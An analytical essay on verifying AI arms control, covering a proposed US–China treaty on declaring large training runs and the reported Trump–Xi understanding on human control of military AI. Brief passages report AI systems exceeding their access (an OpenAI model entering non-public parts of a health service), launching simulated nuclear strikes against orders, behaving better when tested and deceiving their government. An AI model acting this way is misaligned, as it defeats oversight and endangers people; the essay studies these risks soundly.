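He wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once their internal models passed a set level, companies would publish the models' best scores, keep a public safety case up to date and let employees criticise it without permission. He is not very confident in these proposals and hopes governments will make some of them compulsory. Companies' promises would be weakest against a state project, because a government that took over the work could classify it and forbid employees to speak. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the reporting duties into law before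 the project began and apply them to the government as well.

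## A treaty requiring states to declare large AI training runs

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspections of a rival's AI project. The state would still have to decide what to inspect. Daley examines one answer, a treaty between the United States and China that he calls a deliberately demanding reference case. It would forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the types of chip it covered, unless the country declared the run in advance and let others monitor it.

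The treaty would give each country warning of the other's largest projects without limiting what either country's models could do. Daley thinks this could appeal to both governments if they expect development to continue anyway and doubt that a short lead would become a lasting monopoly. They would also have to care more about avoiding the cost of an emergency effort to catch up than about keeping their work secret. If a small lead could be decisive, the country in front would have no reason to declare its runs. Daley assumes that the two countries share an interest in warning and does not try to prove it.

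Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computer clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask to visit a site if the figures did not match. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would have to cooperate too.

### How large a large run is

Daley does not set a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. Those four would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of them would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP.

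Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. A million chips would finish the same run in 29 days, so a treaty meant to give warning would need checks every few weeks.

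An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP is a million times smaller than a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Eight chips, which fit in one server, would finish it in under four days and draw about 12 kilowatts.

### Four claims to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the problem into four claims that inspectors need to confirm: that declared work happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres or collections of chips are hidden. Daley's treaty makes the second claim easy to check, because a large run complies as long as the country declares it and allows monitoring.

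A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 95 per cent of undeclared runs in known data centres but only 40 per cent of those in hidden ones, the treaty's real detection rate is about 40 per cent.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The layers would support one another. For example, a government that tampered with its chips would need engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal it.

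### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, much as Franck and colleagues wanted to account for every pound of uranium.

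Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of factories at fewer than 20. They wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers have drafted an agreement to halt work on superintelligence. They think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

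Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it has not identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. Owners who never published the purchase are probably using most of these for ordinary work, but 100,000 of them could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 290 days.

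Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has identified sites that hold about 15 per cent of the chips. Under a treaty, each country would have to list its chips and their locations, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Cameras could then monitor whether chips leave the building. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing data centres with their plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants.

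None of this would reveal chips that a country had left off its list. But if inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, they would need to search thoroughly for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

### Finding a site from outside

Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

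The table applies this finding to the illustrative chip above, with each run lasting about 290 days.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 150 MW | Usually |
| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 15 MW | Usually |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Much less often |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.15 MW | Hardly ever |

Electricity records can help, but many other businesses use a lot of power around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of those, but not the 10,000 to 30,000 that the same study estimated were above 0.1 megawatts.

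A government that wanted to hide a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the largest of these difficult to hide. Their 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Satellite images also show only that a data centre exists, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to their six layers.

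### Checking what known chips have done

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they have computed. One way is to rerun parts of the declared training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so inspectors could choose some intervals at random and repeat them with the declared code and data. If the result roughly matches the next saved copy, that part of the run probably happened as declared. If 5 per cent of the intervals were falsely declared, rerunning 50 of them would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one false interval.

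No developer would willingly give its model, code and data to a rival's inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the work on a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so they could trust the result. The inspected country would control the room and let out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". This resembles the information barrier that physicists designed for inspecting nuclear warheads. Nobody has built such a cluster for a treaty, and researchers still lack tests that a determined government could not fool.

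Repeating declared work also does not help inspectors find work that a developer left out. To find it, they would have to account for the chips' time. A site with 100,000 of the illustrative chips can do about 10²⁷ operations in 290 days. If the declared jobs account for 99 per cent of that, the other 1 per cent is still 10²⁵ operations, enough for a run that each of the four proposals with numerical thresholds would ban or regulate.

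Sensors could help verify declarations by showing whether chips used more power than the declared work required. Baker and colleagues expect these measurements to be imprecise, which makes them better suited to a high threshold than a low one.

Inspectors could also monitor data traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors would keep only a time-stamped hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the content. If they later questioned a declaration, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The method does not cover data centres that inspectors do not know about.

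Chips could keep signed records of their own activity, which would be more exact than any outside measurement. However, Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand a hostile government. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option for data centres that are not supposed to train large models. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could still run models to answer users' questions but would be very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

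### People who might talk

A large training run needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one report. With 30 people, the chance would be 26 per cent.

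The real chance would probably be lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments did not get Vladimir Pasechnik's account of it until 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a project by doing more of the research.

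Rewards and protection could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, another MIRI paper, Scher (2026) cites an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview staff, though they would have to spot lies or inconsistencies in the answers.

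Intelligence agencies can look for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and intercept messages, without the other country's cooperation. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective ways of finding covert projects. A joint secretariat would have no spies of its own, so it would probably depend on tips from governments, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq.

### What is ready

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
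|---|---|---|
| Chip register, visits and cameras | Where declared chips are | Technically possible now |
| Tracking from the factory | Where new chips go | Possible now, if a few companies and governments cooperate |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | In use, but weak for small sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any violation that people know about | Available now, with uncertain results |
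| Chips that report their location | Where chips are, without a visit | At least two years away when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a declaration is true | Needs better tests and a shared secure cluster |
| Power sensors and traffic recorders | Whether known chips did undeclared work | Research |
| Signed records from chips | What each chip computed | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure against a state |

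The methods ready now can mostly show where chips are, while most methods for showing what chips have done still need research. As late as June 2026, Scher wrote that checks on chip use first needed significant research and development. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one of the main approaches, a tamper-resistant device that sits beside the chip.

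Governments could partly make up for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. An inspector who can stay in a data centre and question its engineers needs fewer sophisticated sensors, but also learns more secrets. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be feasible even at short notice if governments wanted them enough.

### Research below any threshold

The treaty would not cover small experiments, although these can make large runs more effective. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements in training methods that the developers of Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Scher puts that cap at around 10²¹ FLOP, the size of the four-day experiment described above. About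 half, not necessarily the same ones, would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

These experiments would not break Daley's treaty. But better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three a year according to an estimate that Barnett cites. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take about 1.2×10²⁵. Around 1,200 chips could then train it in 290 days, using less than 2 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss the site.

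Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but with each reduction the treaty would have to cover more sites that are harder to find. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a particular capability forever. They think it could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

Barnett's finding may exaggerate how much researchers can do with a few chips. He counted only the experiments that appeared in published papers, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work of confirming that a method still helps in a large model. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small tests fail at larger scale. The computation behind these improvements was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need around 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and some of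 that research would be large enough for a treaty to cover.

### Distinguishability and integration

Technical limits are only part of the difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies and uses two variables to explain why states limit some and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

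Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Drones, cyber weapons and space technology fall into this zone, and states have reached almost no arms control agreements on such technologies. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, but it has fewer uses, so states have been able to accept close inspection.

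AI seems to belong in the dead zone. The same chips and often the same model can serve a bank or an army, and a single data centre may serve both. Daley's treaty partly avoids this problem because it covers every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. They would only have to distinguish large training runs from other uses of the same chips, such as answering users' questions. That is difficult, but it depends more on measurement than on judging intent. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles of certain ranges, whether they were nuclear or conventional.

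The treaty would do much less about integration. An inspector who checks a data centre's records could learn which sites do secret government work, how quickly the country could assemble more computing power, and how its best laboratory trains models. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the treaty would move AI closer to warships and aircraft, which are in wide use but fairly easy to tell apart from civilian versions. States have verified limits on those weapons through their own intelligence and restricted inspections. But undeclared training runs are much harder to detect than warships, so inspectors would need more access than naval treaties gave them.

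### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. A country that fears what inspectors could learn gives them less data, and the other side becomes less sure that it is complying. AI tools can extract more from the limited data, which improves detection but also makes it harder to predict what else the data will reveal. For example, a series of simple compliance reports, combined with power records and job advertisements, might show when a laboratory is close to finishing a new model. The inspected country must also consider what its rival could learn from the same data years later with better tools. It therefore assumes the worst and restricts access further, while its rival asks for more.

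Domestic politics can speed up this cycle. Gallagher showed that governments choose how much doubt to accept, as they did over nuclear tests in 1963, so a treaty's opponents can cite any remaining uncertainty as a reason to reject it. Negotiators then demand stricter inspections, which revives the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a better monitor may reduce both the number of visits needed to deter cheating and the number a country can safely allow.

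Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets they come across, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected and kept. One example would be the secure cluster that gives only a "pass" or "fail". Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow tasks, but says nobody knows whether this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

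He also wants both countries to start testing equipment together before they negotiate, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban, but in much shorter cycles. The tests should measure how quickly each method gives warning as well as how much it detects. If inspectors discover a run only after the country has trained and copied the model, the information is still useful, but it comes too late for a response.

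Daley's warning about this loop is plausible, but he has no example of it happening with AI. Inspectors at Votkinsk faced a similar conflict and resolved it by agreeing to X-ray only part of each missile. That was easier than it would be for AI training because the part they needed to see was fixed and everyone knew what it looked like. Training methods change every few months, so negotiators would have to keep revisiting what inspectors may see.

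### The count-and-cap objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that treating AI as such a weapon is a "category error". They point out that the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. They also expect that China would cheat, while the United States would obey because its courts enforce treaties.

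They would rather use export controls to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing the count-and-cap objection, and that they then edited it. The argument still has to be judged on its merits.

Daley's best reply is that his treaty would cover only very large training runs, without counting models or capping what they can do. Such runs are visible because they need chips, power and coordination, and they leave evidence before the model is finished. He calls this a warning indicator and accepts that it will not work forever. Some newer models, for instance, gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run. Negotiators would have to revise what the treaty monitors as the technology changed.

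The policy Dodge and Hochberg favour, export controls, also depends on tracking chips. They describe the supply of chips and chip-making tools as a chokepoint, but complain that enforcement is poor. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Export controls, like the treaty, will fail if governments cannot keep track of chips. Records good enough to enforce the controls could also be used to check declarations. Unlike a treaty, export controls don't need China's agreement, but they give the United States no right to see what China does with the chips it already has or makes itself.

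The objection is stronger against a treaty limiting how countries use AI. Declaring a training run would not show whether the finished model was used to write legal documents or choose military targets, and checking deployed systems would be a separate problem.

Dodge and Hochberg's concern about cheating is also serious, because journalists or the courts would be more likely to expose an undeclared American run than a Chinese one. Even with equal inspection rights, the United States would know less about Chinese runs than China would know about American ones. The United States would therefore have more reason than China to insist on visits, interviews and control of the chip supply before signing. It would also have less reason to sign if it believed it was well ahead.

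## The Trump–Xi understanding on human control of military AI

Daley's treaty would not restrict how armies use AI models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping apparently discussed the military use of AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI.

### What Bessent said

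Bessent described the agreement in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). He also said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

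These versions would allow different things. Taken literally, the version about "any military decisions" would rule out the Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980 and which can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. The version about "major military actions" would probably allow it. The version about launching operations is the weakest, because an officer could order an offensive and leave drones to choose every target. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike, which the American government has not said.

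The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. He did not specifically mention military AI in that passage, and Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi had already called for AI to stay "under human control". His words in Shenzhen therefore need not reflect a new commitment.

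According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the White House did not answer a request for further comment before publication. Bessent's interview is therefore fairly good evidence that the leaders agreed on something general, but poor evidence of what either country has promised to do.

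A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. The minister had written down what he said, but nobody outside the two governments knows the exact words used in Shenzhen.

Biden and Xi's pledge of November 2024 was narrower than the Shenzhen understanding but firmer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes a White House statement that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point, which China had never done before. The Shenzhen understanding seems to extend the principle to conventional forces, but only the American side has described it that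 way.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

The two governments published an agreement on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "SI" where the Chinese write "AI". The governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. Trump had posted before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", so the agreement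 went further than he had seemed to want.

Bessent had prepared the dialogue with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary did not list these topics. The next exchange was due in November, but a week after the speech neither government had announced a separate date. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as that exchange.

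Even less is known about the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. This was still unclear on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which adds that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

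EconoTimes also reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether American spies were responsible. A quick warning from Washington that the intrusion was accidental might have helped, but a government that was spying would say the same thing. The two countries would need to agree beforehand on what evidence should come with a warning, such as records of what the model did.

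Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. The past use of hotlines supports his view. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the Moscow hotline to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. But in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

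### What would show that a human decided?

Someone who sees a missile hit a ship cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. To verify human control, another state would need evidence that the weapon could not fire without a person's consent, and that this person had the time and information to refuse.

Logs would be the most direct evidence because they could record who approved each attack, when, and what the screen showed. But they would also expose targets and the sensors that found them, and their owner could forge them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that displays perfect records of consulting an ally, while the ally's answer has no effect on the model behind it. This risk is a good reason to have a separate device keep the log.

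An accurate log would still show only that someone had approved an attack. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed. The Israeli army said its analysts checked targets independently. At that rate, one officer could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift, and the log would record each as a human decision. The share of recommendations that officers reject would be more useful. If they accept all of 10,000 recommendations, their approval is probably a formality. A government could share this figure without naming any target, although its rival would have to take it on trust.

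States can easily provide published doctrine, but it reveals much less. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and officials decide what is appropriate. A rival can learn from doctrine what officers are supposed to do, but an army can have a secret rule for wartime.

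Joint exercises would let foreign officers watch a unit ask for permission, receive a refusal and stand down. The visitors could ask their hosts to cut the radio link to a drone and see whether it returned or kept attacking. The hosts would choose the equipment and its settings, so the exercise would show only that the unit could keep a person in control. If the exercises exposed too many tactics, the two sides could talk through a hypothetical crisis instead.

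They could also test the models. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which researchers put five language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the simulations were artificial, so the studies are weak evidence about the systems armies use now.

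Tests are generally better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. A model that passed every one of 300 independent trials could still plausibly fail nearly 100 times in 10,000 similar situations. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in a war. Testing a model's judgement does not establish whether a person has to approve its recommendations.

Inspecting the model itself would expose the most secret information and might reveal little about human control. Inspectors with access to its weights could copy it, but nobody can yet tell from the weights what a model will do in a crisis. The software and hardware around the model would be more useful to inspect, because they determine whether it can fire a weapon. Inspectors could check, for example, that the firing circuit needed a physical key, but this would not stop an officer from turning the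 key whenever the system recommended firing.

### Software after the inspectors leave

Inspectors could use neutron measurements to distinguish an SS-20 missile from an SS-25, and the finding stayed valid after they left because a missile's type does not change. With drone software, an engineer could remove the step that requires human approval, copy the change to thousands of drones in an afternoon and restore the original before the next inspection, without changing the drones' appearance.

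Inspectors could record a hash of the approved software and compare it with the hash of whatever software they found later. A secure chip in each weapon could also report which version the weapon was running. But armies update software often, and each legitimate update would change the hash and require another inspection. Few commanders would let their weapons send reports to the enemy during a war, when the temptation to remove human approval would be greatest.

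A state could therefore comply honestly with every peacetime inspection and abandon human control on the first day of fighting. Removing human control through a software change might take minutes, whereas breaking out of the INF Treaty would have required building missiles, which takes months and gives the other side time to respond.

Preparation would take longer, because an army would be reckless to rely in battle on a mode it had never tried. It would want test flights, trained crews and plans for stopping drones that attacked the wrong side. Intelligence agencies might notice some of this activity, but they would learn only that the army could fight without human approval, not that it intended to. As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding doesn't forbid that ability.

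### A research programme for verification

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory but write in a personal capacity, say that no method can currently verify whether an advanced military model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They want AI researchers to work with arms control specialists to develop one.

States would first negotiate which parts of a system to share with inspectors, such as weights, code, training data or logs, and how to protect the rest. They would also set up monitoring of the computing power each country uses for military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and propose research to test this. If they are right, states could agree on limits for military AI without restricting civilian companies.

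This part of the proposal seems weak. The American and Chinese armed forces often adapt models that companies trained for civilians, which usually takes far less computation than training them. A small program on a drone can also pick out a target. Monitors who counted only military computing could therefore miss most of what made a system dangerous. Shared logs would be more useful for checking human control, if governments could agree on what to remove from them.

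Fujimoto and Benz also claim that states could not realistically enforce any arms control agreement if armies deployed such models today, because a model might deceive its own government and attack against orders. This claim is too strong for an agreement that keeps weapons out of the model's control. If a model cannot fire weapons, other states have less need to predict what it would do. Their own argument for human control partly relies on this point. They suggest that each country should want its adversary's weapons under human command because fully autonomous weapons would be worse, even if it does not trust the adversary's officers.

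In September 1983, the computers used by Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. He could doubt the report because he had some time and a reason to be suspicious. An officer who sees only a model's summary may have neither, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He said the Chinese military wanted AI so that it could decide faster than its enemies, which would make that pressure worse.

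### Who would learn what

Other proposals for openness about military AI ask for much less than inspection. They differ mainly in who receives the information.

| Measure | What it would reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Which governments accept its principles; how their systems were built and tested | Principles to everyone; technical details to a state's own defence staff |
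| Closing documents of the summits on responsible military AI | Which governments support broad principles | Everyone |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | How governments vote, and any views they submit | Everyone |
| Published military policies | Who is supposed to approve the use of force | Everyone |
| Summaries of Article 36 reviews | The conditions under which lawyers consider a weapon lawful | The public, or chosen allies |
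| Procurement rules | Which controls and records suppliers must build in | Suppliers and auditors; rivals too, if published |
| Notifications | That an exercise or accident is taking place | Usually the other government |

Nearly 60 states have endorsed the Political Declaration, but China and Russia have not. It calls for operators to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version, which the United States published in February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed that November omitted this.

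The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of both leading AI powers. China endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the one from Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, but neither country signed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Nine months later, if Bessent is right, their leaders privately agreed on a principle much like those their governments had refused to sign. A government that refuses to sign such a document may object to something else in the text or to the forum, so its refusal is weak evidence that it rejects human control.

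The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against the one that followed in 2025. Both resolutions asked governments for their views, which a government can give without describing any of its systems.

Procurement rules could do more by requiring suppliers to build in an approval step and a log that is hard to alter, both of which an auditor could check before the military paid. The rules might be public while the test results stayed secret. Congress could also make human control a legal duty. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed, according to Frudd, who also notes that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A law would be better evidence of American intentions than a television interview, because Congress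 and sometimes the courts could hold the Pentagon to it. A Chinese law would be less convincing, since China has no independent court or legislature to enforce it against the army.

### The military objection

Armed forces have a good reason not to explain exactly how people control their weapons. An enemy who knew that a drone needed approval by radio would jam the radio. If approval took 30 seconds, the enemy would try to attack in 20, and if one headquarters gave all the approvals, the enemy would bomb it. An enemy could also learn from samples of a log which disguises had fooled a sensor. In Green and Long's terms, these details are clandestine capabilities, even if the rule that a person must decide is not one.

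Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge this transparency–security trade-off. They also cite a view that successful arms control can make war more likely by disturbing the balance of power. A government might fear a similar disturbance if it waited for human approval in battle while its rival secretly did not.

This is a good objection to sharing detailed logs or weights, but a much weaker one to stating in general terms who may authorise an attack. The Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those. In such an exchange, they could compare how they train officers to question a model's advice, without saying what the model is for.

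Some useful rules can be checked by watching how a ship or aircraft behaves, without access to its software. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had been harassing each other, agreed on signals and safe behaviour at sea and on regular meetings to discuss incidents. Each captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, although better relations may explain part of the change. The United States and China have had similar rules since 2014 and could extend them to unmanned ships and aircraft, with agreed signals and a minimum distance from crewed vessels.

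Modest measures are most likely to work where governments would want human control anyway. Few leaders would let software start a war, whatever the other side did, so a promise not to do so needs little verification. Governments are much more tempted to drop human approval when a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, or when drones have lost contact with their operators. Bessent's word "major" probably excludes these cases.
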